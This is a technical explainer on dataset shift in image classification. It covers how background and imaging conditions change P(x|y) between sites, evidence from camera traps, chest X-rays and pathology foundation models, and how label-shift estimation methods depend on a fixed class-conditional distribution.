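# When P(x|y) changes between sites: background, imaging conditions and the label-shift assumption

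## What changes when a classifier moves to a new site?

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes from examples that people have labelled. Those examples usually come from a few places, such as two or three hospitals, one region, or a handful of camera positions, and the classifier is then used somewhere else. Researchers call any difference between the training examples and the pictures from the new site *dataset shift*. Much of their work on it concerns one form, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same. Many real moves change both the proportions and the appearance of the classes.

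Camera traps, which biologists leave in one spot to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them, are a convenient example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera had its own mix of species and its own background, which hardly changed between pictures. Some cameras lit the night with infrared and others with a white flash. Suppose a wildlife agency trains a classifier on ten of these cameras and then sets up an eleventh. The same kind of coyote may be common at the new camera but rare in the training pictures, and it may stand in front of dry scrub instead of grass. Beery and colleagues kept to a single region so that the animals and plants would stay much the same, but their classifiers still made about twice as many errors at cameras outside the training set.

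### Label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift

Some notation is needed. The *source* is the set of sites that supplied the labelled training data. The *target* is the new site, which supplies only unlabelled data. A site is any place with its own conditions of data collection. Write x for an input, y for its class, and p_s and p_t for probabilities at the source and at the target. The joint probability of an input and a class can be split up in two ways:

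p(x,y) = p(y) P(x|y) = p(x) P(y|x)

The class proportions, p(y), are also called the label marginal or the prevalence. The class-conditional distribution, P(x|y), describes how inputs vary within one class. For coyotes, it covers the ways a picture of one can look and how often each occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each class for a given picture. The joint distribution of pictures and classes can always be written as either P(x|y)p(y) or P(y|x)p(x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that the first form is convenient where the class causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms or a species determines body shape.

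*Label shift* means that p(y) changes between source and target while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, coyotes might go from 5 to 30 per cent of the pictures, while the distribution of coyote pictures stays the same. Other names for this include prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change.

*Covariate shift* means that p(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Some kinds of picture become more common and others less common, but any given picture has the same probability of showing a coyote at both sites.

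*Conditional shift* means that P(x|y) changes, whether or not p(y) does. Both may well change at once. *Relaxed label shift* means that p(y) can change freely but P(x|y) can change only to a limited extent.

Label shift and covariate shift ordinarily exclude each other, because a change in class proportions alters P(y|x) for every picture that could belong to more than one class. However, both definitions can hold together if each input can belong to only one class, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, because P(y|x) is then always 0 or 1 and does not change with the proportions. González and colleagues rule out this overlap by requiring that P(x|y) also change under covariate shift. Other writers do not add that condition, which is one reason "covariate shift" covers different situations in different papers.

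### Semantic and non-semantic features

A classifier's input has semantic and non-semantic features. The semantic features, c, are the part of the input that makes an example a member of its class, such as the shape of a coyote in a photo. The non-semantic features, b, sometimes called nuisances, include vegetation, lighting, the make of the scanner and the stain on a tissue slide. We consider the case where p(c|y) is the same at every site but p(b|y) is not.

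If c and b are independent once the class is known, then

P(x|y) = p(c|y) p(b|y)

and a change in the right-hand factor changes the product. Say that 70 per cent of the coyote pictures at the source show grass, and 10 per cent at the target. A coyote of any given shape in front of grass is then seven times rarer among coyote pictures than it was. Nothing about coyotes has changed, but P(x|y) has, and the label-shift assumption is false.

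In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) use the same factorisation to compare photographs from the United States and Asia. They object that research on label shift generally assumes P(x|y) is fixed, which does not hold between regions. When they evened out the class proportions, much of the accuracy loss between the two regions remained.

The stable quantity is p(c|y), the distribution of the semantic component within each class. *Mitigating Both Covariate and Conditional Shift for Domain Generalization* (2022) instead assumes that this component has a stable distribution over the whole dataset, which is generally false when class proportions change, since a site with more coyotes has more coyote shapes.

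Treating c and b as independent is also a simplification. Mountain hares turn white in winter, so white coats and snowy backgrounds tend to occur together in pictures of hares. Then P(x|y) = p(b|y) p(c|b,y), and a snowier site will show more white hares, so p(c|y) changes along with p(b|y). A weaker assumption allows for this by requiring only that c have the same distribution at both sites among examples that share both class and background. The proportions in which classes and backgrounds combine can change. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) adopt this assumption, which they call group-label shift, in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*. In their medical example, age group replaces background, and old patients may have worse symptoms than middle-aged ones as long as this is equally true at both sites. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes essentially the same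 condition, sparse joint shift, and then narrows it.

### When the class itself looks different

By contrast, p(c|y) changes when the new site has a subspecies with different markings, or is a hospital where the disease takes a milder form. P(x|y) changes as well, so this is still formally conditional shift, but the cause and the prospects for repair are different.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish manifestation shift from acquisition shift by adding an unobserved variable for the patient's true anatomy. Manifestation shift is a change in how a disease appears in the anatomy, while acquisition shift is a change in how the scanner or imaging protocol renders the same anatomy. They see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about the form of the change, but laboratories already have routine steps for acquisition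 shift, such as aligning the images and normalising their intensity.

The names in the two schemes match only roughly:

| What differs between sites | Castro and colleagues | Kalluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Class proportions | prevalence shift | prior shift |
| Semantic features within a class | manifestation shift | design shift (castles, candles) |
| Non-semantic features within a class | acquisition shift (scanner, protocol) | context shift (surroundings) |

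A disease can be milder at the target site without any new form of it appearing. A class often has subgroups, such as early and late cases, and P(x|y) changes if their proportions change, even when each subgroup looks the same as before. The term "semantic shift" can be misleading here because *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the appearance of new classes, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. Here, the source and target are assumed to have the same classes.

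### Re-mixed backgrounds and unseen backgrounds

p(b|y) can change in two ways, and the difference matters for nearly every method.

With *re-mixed backgrounds*, the target has the same backgrounds as the source, but they occur with each class in different proportions. The standard example, which Cheng and colleagues also use, is a classifier for cows and camels. In the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, but at the target many cows stand on sand. The link between animal and ground is a spurious correlation, meaning a site-dependent association between the label and a non-semantic feature.

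With *unseen backgrounds*, the target site has backgrounds that never appear in the training data. *WildIng* (2026), a model for wildlife images, was tested on images from the African savanna and from the desert and juniper woodland of the American Southwest. A classifier trained in one of these regions will be given images from the other with scenery that was absent from its training data.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the distinction a formal basis. They take the features that do not determine the label and sort them by whether both sites have them. In the notation used here, features that only one site has contribute to *diversity shift*:

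D_div = ½ ∫ |p_s(b) − p_t(b)| db, over features found at one site only

Features that both sites have contribute to *correlation shift*:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p_s(b) p_t(b)) Σ_y |p_s(y|b) − p_t(y|b)| db, over features found at both

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare at either site. The definitions assume equal class proportions at the two sites, which can be achieved by re-weighting the samples. Without re-weighting, an increase in the proportion of coyotes would by itself change p(y|b) on every background and look like a correlation shift.

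To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which site an example came from, then compare the densities of its learned features. Most of the datasets they measured have a lot of one shift and little of the other. The camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, mainly have diversity shift. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, where handwritten digits are coloured so that the correlation between colour and label in training is reversed in the test. A method that does well on artificially re-mixed data may therefore do badly at a new hospital.

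If every pairing of class and background occurs at the source, however rarely, the labelled examples show how the classifier behaves on each pairing, and a correction can start from those examples. If a background never occurs at the source, the classifier's performance on it depends on how the classifier extrapolates. In an intermediate case, the source has many images of sand and many of cows, but none of a cow on sand. Ye and colleagues' definitions count this as correlation shift, because the background occurs at the source. The model of Cheng and colleagues does not cover it, because they relate the two sites by a finite ratio for each pairing, so a pairing absent from the source must also be absent from the target.

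### Where the split is open to dispute

Measurement can't determine which features belong in c and which in b, so someone has to decide. Habitat is an obvious difficulty. A naturalist with a blurred night picture of a hoofed animal should look at the terrain before naming it, since some species keep to open grassland and others to forest. A classifier that ignores the terrain loses real evidence. Kalluri and colleagues make a similar point about their scene pictures, where they expect context to help. Their example also shows how fine the distinction can be, since for the class "living room" they count sofas and tables as foreground, and the floor, roof and walls as background.

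Ye and colleagues offer a causal definition, in which semantic features are those the labelling rule depends on, so an aeroplane gets the same label whether it is parked or flying. This definition works well for objects but less well for diagnoses. No pathologist would define a tumour by the patient's age, but age is good evidence of how likely the tumour is.

When a classifier moves between sites, a more useful criterion is whether the association between species and background stays the same. If a species keeps to forest at every site, and the forest is similar across sites, then p(b|y) is stable and the background does not harm a label-shift method. If the species appears in forest at the source only because the cameras there were in forest, the association will mislead the classifier at the next site. The same feature can be stable across some sites and not others, and anyone who sorts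 features this way should be able to say why they expect the association to hold or break.

### Why a new scanner is not simply covariate shift

Papers on imaging often classify a change of equipment as covariate shift. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names different acquisition devices as a common cause. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner differences under covariate shift, with P(Y|X) fixed, but soon afterwards also uses scanners to illustrate conditional shift. González and colleagues give a damaged sensor and a change of lighting as examples of covariate shift. Covariate shift means that the inputs differ but P(y|x) is the same at both sites, and a new scanner can change P(y|x) in at least two ways.

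A different scanner may change what a pixel value means. Suppose that healthy tissue has a grey value of about 100 and a tumour about 140 on the source site's scanner, and that the target site's scanner adds 40 to every value. A patch at 140 is then a tumour at the source but healthy tissue at the target, so P(y|x) for that patch has reversed. A classifier that sees the whole image may be able to work out the offset from the surrounding tissue, but one that sees only the patch cannot.

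The choice of scanner may also carry information about the patient. In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and staff use a portable X-ray machine, which leaves a recognisable marking, for 80 per cent of those with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the others. If a portable image shows lungs whose appearance is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, the odds of pneumonia are 2 × (0.8/0.2), or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. At a second hospital, pneumonia is just as common but staff use the portable machine for everyone, so the same image gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

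In general, with two classes labelled 1 and 0 and with c and b independent given the class, the log-odds of class 1 change between source and target by

log [p_t(1)/p_t(0)] − log [p_s(1)/p_s(0)] + log [p_t(b|1)/p_t(b|0)] − log [p_s(b|1)/p_s(b|0)]

The terms without b are the same for every picture, and under label shift they are the only terms. The terms with b vary with the background. Covariate shift requires the whole sum to be zero for every picture. Cheng and colleagues make the same comparison for their model, in which the log-odds stay the same under covariate shift, change by a constant under label shift, and change by an amount that depends on the group under group-label shift.

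The name "covariate shift" is accurate under some conditions. One is that c determines the class with certainty. In Tamang and colleagues' example of covariate shift, a dog sits on grass in the training pictures and wears a raincoat against a dark background in the test pictures, but a clear photograph still identifies it as a dog. Camera traps often produce images that are blurred, dark or show only part of the animal, so the class is less certain. The name is also accurate if class proportions stay the same and the new equipment makes each kind of image more or less common by the same factor in every class, because the terms with b then cancel. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) keeps this common factor but also lets class proportions change. Label shift is then the special case in which the factor equals 1.

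If a new site's scanner produces images unlike any at the source, p_s(x) is zero for those images and P_s(y|x) is undefined. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift in which the process that generates the data stays the same. This assumption may hold for a given scanner, but the source data cannot confirm it.

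## How much do background and imaging conditions matter at real sites?

Much of the evidence comes from camera traps, chest X-rays and tissue slides, and some of it supports stronger claims than the rest. A network's internal features may reveal which hospital an image came from, which does no harm by itself. A classifier may also use that information to classify images, which can raise its accuracy at the hospitals it was trained on. Its accuracy suffers at a new hospital if the associations it learned no longer hold there. Researchers sometimes show that the features reveal the hospital and infer that the classifier will fail elsewhere, which does not follow.

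### Separating appearance from class proportions

Accuracy can also fall at a new site just because the class proportions differ. Suppose a camera-trap classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of empty pictures and 60 per cent of pictures with an animal. Its accuracy is 88 per cent at a camera where 80 per cent of the pictures are empty, but 70.5 per cent at one where 30 per cent are empty, even though each class looks the same at both cameras.

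Recall, the share of a class's examples that the classifier gets right, avoids this problem. For a fixed classifier h,

recall(y) = ∫ 1[h(x) = y] P(x|y) dx

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula does not contain p(y). If recall for a class differs between two sites by more than chance, then P(x|y) differs too.

With two classes, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) has the same property, but only within a single site. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If researchers pool data from hospitals with different disease rates, a classifier can raise its AUC by recognising the hospital. Precision, the share of "coyote" answers that are correct, always depends on class proportions, and so does the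 F1 score, which combines precision with recall.

### Camera traps

Beery and colleagues (2018) chose nine of their 20 cameras at random as new sites and set one aside for validation. At the remaining ten, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so that season and vegetation would be much the same in both sets. This gave 13,553 training pictures, 15,827 test pictures from familiar cameras and 23,275 from new cameras. Their classifier misclassified 19.1 per cent of the animal pictures from familiar cameras and 41.0 per cent of those from new ones.

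The two test sets had similar species proportions overall, so Beery and colleagues thought class proportions probably did not explain the gap. This check is informal. Their main figures are overall error rates, and their species-level figures use precision, which depends on class proportions.

Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rate to 8.1 per cent at familiar cameras and 19.6 per cent at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, which helps at every camera, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to removing the background. The remaining gap could come from lighting, camera type, unfamiliar poses or the scenery still inside the crop.

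More training pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on crops from new cameras rose from 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the pictures to 83.4 per cent with all of them.

Moving to new cameras hurt models' ability to find animals less than their ability to name them. The mean average precision of Beery and colleagues' detectors, a combined measure of missed animals and false alarms, fell from about 77 per cent at familiar cameras to about 71 per cent at new ones. When the detectors could use a whole burst of pictures, their precision on this measure was about 85 per cent at both. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in constructed pictures of land birds and water birds. They strengthened the association between bird type and background in training from 50 to 95 per cent, keeping the number of pictures the same,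 and tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird type and background. With one standard network, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird rose from 5.7 to 12.6 per cent, while the share mistaken for background rose only from 2.6 to 4.0 per cent. Since the test set was the same, the change in the training backgrounds caused the extra errors.

iWildCam is a much larger camera-trap dataset, with 323 cameras and 182 classes, one of them for empty pictures. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between real sites, includes a version in which classifiers train on some cameras and are then used at others. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) found no loss of accuracy at new cameras in its own iWildCam experiment. It suggests that the large number of training cameras may have prevented overfitting.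 Beery and colleagues, who saw little change between two and ten training cameras, also expected the gap to narrow with many more.

Accuracy is a weak measure for iWildCam, however, because common classes dominate it and each camera has its own mix of species. If the new cameras had more of the easy classes, that change in mix could hide a loss from unfamiliar backgrounds. Comparing recall species by species would separate the two effects for common species, but rare species probably have too few pictures at the new cameras for a reliable estimate.

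Tests of newer wildlife models in new regions have a related problem, because several things change at once. *WildIng* was tested on African images with 46 classes and American images with 16, and the two regions differ in scenery, species and class proportions. This is a realistic test of use in a new region, but we can't tell from an overall score how much of any loss comes from the background.

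### Chest X-rays at different hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana University's network. They kept each NIH and Mount Sinai patient in either the training or the test set, and used Indiana only for testing. The AUCs were:

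| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each figure comes from a single hospital system, so different rates of pneumonia cannot explain why the Mount Sinai classifier's score fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and P(x|y) must have differed between the two sites.

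Imaging conditions were only one possible reason. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all from outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser standard for labels than the other two sites, counting a case as positive if the radiologist said pneumonia was possible. The "pneumonia" class therefore covered different patients at different hospitals, and correcting for scanners alone would not have made the classes match.

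When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained classifier on NIH and Mount Sinai images pooled together, its AUC was 0.931. Within each hospital, it did about as well as a classifier trained only on that hospital's images. It got the high pooled score largely by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

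A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but the hospital could still have been identified without them. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and Zech and colleagues found afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

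In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital was associated with pneumonia. Each training set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. When the rate was 5 per cent at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. The hospitals' images still differed, but knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 at the training hospitals and 0.683 at Indiana.

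Most of the 0.258 gap in the Mount Sinai case came from the AUC rising by 0.160 at the training hospitals. At Indiana it fell by 0.091, from 0.732 to 0.641. The difference between familiar and new sites can therefore exaggerate how much worse a classifier has become. The jointly trained classifier in the table had the largest drop at Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but also the best score there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are uncertain, and the 95 per cent intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

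The link between hospital and label is strongest when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this situation, which was common in early COVID-19 work. For their first dataset, they took 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives from NIH. Classifiers trained on it did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

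DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers used irrelevant features. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. They also checked whether the gap came from a difference in what the labels meant, but counting Spanish images as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of the disease did not close it.

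Their external test may even have overstated how well the classifier generalizes. The Spanish positives and negatives also came from separate collections, and some differences in patient positioning between positives and negatives appeared in both datasets. A classifier that relied on positioning could have kept part of its score. Good results at one new hospital are therefore weak evidence that a classifier bases its predictions on the lungs.

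### Pathology foundation models

Since 2025, much of the research on this question has been about pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled tissue slides. They turn each new image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular diagnosis. Because the training slides often come from many laboratories, one might expect that differences in staining and scanning would not affect the embeddings.

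An earlier test, Camelyon17 in WILDS, uses small patches of tissue, labelled by whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). The validation and test images come from different hospitals. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, classifiers lost accuracy at new hospitals in this dataset. It has far fewer sites than iWildCam.

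de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, checked whether ten foundation models still encode the medical centre. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres, with equal numbers for each available combination. Using the embeddings, a simple classifier identified the centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83 per cent.

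De Jong and colleagues also examined whether the centre affected the diagnosis. Their nearest-neighbour classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among the most similar patches. For the patches it got wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from, using only the two cancer types with images from all five centres. By chance, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. With a model called Phikon-v2, over 95 per cent of the closest ones did. This is good evidence that the centre influenced the classifier's predictions. However, the team trained and tested it on the same five centres, so the study does not measure how much worse it would do at a new one.

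De Jong and colleagues summarised each model with a robustness index, in which they divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A neighbour that matches on both counts adds to both totals, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The later benchmark PathoROB uses a different formula:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre. The index is 1 if biology dominates completely and 0 if the centre does, so a 0.8 here and a 1.2 on the older index are on different scales.

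*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB and used it to compare 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres. It found deficits in every model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, gives the range of the models' scores as 0.463 to 0.877. It also reports that standardising the stain and correcting the embeddings for centre, even together, did not fully remove the loss of performance across centres.

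Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, provide more direct evidence on the step from encoding the centre to losing accuracy. For each image they find the five nearest images of type SO and the five nearest of type OS, leaving out those from the same slide. With d as the average distance to each group, the margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

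A positive margin means that tissue of the same class from other centres is closer than tissue of another class from the same centre.

On slides from the Camelyon collection, nearest-neighbour classifiers identified the centre with a balanced accuracy (the average recall over classes) of 0.91 to 1.00 across 20 models, and separated tumour from normal tissue with 0.93 to 0.99. CONCH and Hibou-L both scored 0.97 on tumour recognition, but the margin was zero or negative for 22.5 per cent of images with CONCH and 99.3 per cent with Hibou-L. A test of tumour recognition that mixes familiar centres would not have revealed this difference.

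Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on sets in which the association between centre and diagnosis ranged from none to complete. Models with higher typical margins lost less performance as the association grew. On Camelyon, the rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 at familiar centres and 0.64 at unseen ones. A weaker correlation is expected at unseen centres because the classifier also has to handle stains and scanners absent from its training data.

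In one case from their prostate biopsy data, this second difficulty dominated. A classifier built on the Prov-GigaPath model had a balanced accuracy of 0.548 on unseen data, barely above guessing, even when centre and diagnosis were unrelated in training. Balancing the training data cannot fix this kind of failure, because a spurious correlation in that data did not cause it.

### Whether scale has reduced the dependence

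Larger training sets seem to have helped somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. Models trained on more data usually differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra data caused the robustness.

The number of parameters matters less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models and two older convolutional networks on four tissue datasets. The foundation models were generally more robust, but the gains levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with over a billion did no better. The tests used software to find the blur, noise or stain change that most harmed each classifier within a set limit, so they were harsher than an ordinary change of laboratory.

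Yajnik and colleagues also divided each class into clusters of similar images and tested on clusters left out of training, which changes P(x|y) by design. The average loss of AUC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another. Large and mid-sized foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while earlier or smaller ones and the convolutional networks lost more, up to 0.36. But the AUC on the left-out clusters stopped improving beyond about 600 million parameters. Clusters are a rough substitute for hospitals, since they may differ in the kind of tissue as well as in how the scanner renders it.

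Comparisons within model families suggest the same. In Grisi and colleagues' Camelyon results, Virchow2 had a slightly higher median margin than Virchow, at 0.20 against 0.16, but Phikon-v2 was no better than Phikon. Hibou-L scored −0.44, below the smaller Hibou-B at −0.09. Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, and the centre was slightly harder to predict from its embeddings than from those of any pathology model. It was also worse at recognising tumours, at 0.92. Training on tissue slides evidently led many models to encode more information about both disease and the laboratory.

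However, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a February 2026 study of soft tissue tumours, found that several large models were encouragingly robust to controlled changes in staining and scanning, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This does not contradict the results by medical centre, because centres also differ in surgical technique and laboratory protocol, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) points out, and in the patients they treat. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (September 2026) cites an independent benchmark in which the performance of public foundation models still varied appreciably between clinical sites.

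Further training aimed at the problem has a clearer effect than size. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the PathoROB index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the scores converged on about 0.9. The models separated the biological classes about as well as before. The index measures which images lie close together in the embedding, so a higher score alone does not show that diagnoses at a new hospital will be more accurate.

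## Why do label-shift methods assume that P(x|y) stays fixed?

The standard methods for correcting class proportions treat P(x|y) as fixed, although it differed between many of the hospitals and cameras in these studies. The methods need some such assumption because the new site's pictures have no labels, and class proportions cannot be determined from unlabelled pictures alone.

### What the assumption makes possible

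With enough target pictures, one can learn p_t(x), the distribution of pictures at the new site. It depends on the class proportions through

p_t(x) = Σ_y p_t(y) P_t(x|y)

where both factors on the right are unknown. If pictures of grey, dog-like animals become more common, there may be more coyotes, or the local foxes may look more like coyotes. In fact any class proportions at all fit the data, since one can set P_t(x|y) equal to p_t(x) for every class and the sum still comes out right. Nobody would believe that foxes and coyotes look identical, but the unlabelled pictures cannot rule it out. As Tasche (2017) puts it in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, the question has no answer unless the target inherits some property of the source.

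If P(x|y) is fixed, P_s(x|y) can replace P_t(x|y), and the labelled source data contain information about P_s(x|y). The target distribution is then a mixture of known components with unknown weights.

The weights are unique if the components are linearly independent, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, the distributions only have to differ, but with three, independence can fail even if all three differ. For example, if half of all pictures of coyote-wolf hybrids look like coyote pictures and half like wolf pictures, a site with only hybrids produces the same mix of pictures as a site with equal numbers of coyotes and wolves. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that linear independence is sufficient to identify the proportions, and that without it two sets of proportions can fit equally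 well. Every class at the target must also occur at the source.

Estimating P_s(x|y) directly would be very hard for images, which have thousands or millions of pixel values. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) avoids this with a short lemma. A classifier's prediction, ŷ, depends on the class only through the image. If P(x|y) is the same at both sites, then so is P(ŷ|y), the rate at which the classifier gives each prediction for each class. The same holds for anything else computed from the image, so the method can use a few numbers instead of all the pixels.

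### The causal argument for the assumption

The usual reason for expecting P(x|y) to stay fixed is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect, which it calls anticausal prediction. Its example of anticausal prediction is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image. Lipton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, and to object recognition.

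Schölkopf and colleagues model an effect E as a function of a cause C and random noise N, E = φ(C, N). The function and the noise determine P(E|C), which the researchers call the mechanism. They assume that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause contain no information about each other. For example, an epidemic makes a disease more common but gives no reason to think that the disease's symptoms have changed. If the label is the cause, the mechanism is P(x|y), and one would expect it to stay fixed when P(y) changes, which is label shift. If the input is the cause, the same principle leads to covariate shift, with P(y|x) fixed.

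However, this principle does not imply that P(x|y) is stable. Under it, a change in p(y) is no evidence that P(x|y) has changed, but P(x|y) may still change for other reasons. Schölkopf and colleagues allow for this by first working out whether p(y) or P(x|y) is responsible when the distribution of inputs has changed.

They also assume that no unobserved factor affects both cause and effect, and they cite work by Amos Storkey on cases where such a factor exists. The site is often such a factor. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, for example, Mount Sinai Hospital affected both the label and the image. Even if a coyote on a given background looks the same everywhere, P(x|y) changes when a site changes how often coyotes appear on each background, p(b|y). P(x|y) can therefore vary between sites even if the label causes the image at every site.

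Whether the assumption is plausible depends on why the class proportions changed. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from case-control studies, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. If they select people only by disease status, P(x|y) is the same in the study as in the population those people came from. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August and used at the same clinic until January, when cases surge. The X-ray machines haven't changed, so the assumption is reasonable, although a new strain could look different. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, consider diagnostic tools trained at a few hospitals and then used on other populations. The disease still causes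 the symptoms, but the equipment and the patients may differ.

Sometimes even the direction of causation is doubtful. In Lipton and colleagues' example, the label records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician made that diagnosis from the same X-ray, the image caused the label.

### Estimating proportions from the confusion matrix

The simplest way to estimate the target proportions uses the classifier's error rates. Lipton and colleagues call their version Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's predictions and not its internal workings. First, one runs the classifier on labelled source pictures kept out of training and records how often it gives each prediction for each class. These rates form the confusion matrix. Next, one runs it on the target pictures and counts the predictions. The two sets of numbers are related by

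p_t(ŷ) = Σ_y P_t(ŷ|y) p_t(y)

p_t(ŷ) = Σ_y P_s(ŷ|y) p_t(y)   ← uses fixed P(x|y)

The first line is always true. The second replaces the unknown target error rates with the source error rates, which leaves a set of linear equations to solve for p_t(y).

Suppose that a classifier flags 90 per cent of coyote pictures as coyotes and 10 per cent of all other pictures. At a new camera it flags 26 per cent of the pictures. If P(x|y) is fixed and π is the proportion of coyotes, then 0.26 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so

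π = (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2

Of 1,000 pictures, 200 show coyotes, and the classifier flags 180 of those. It also flags 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260. Counting the flagged pictures would overestimate the proportion of coyote pictures by 6 percentage points.

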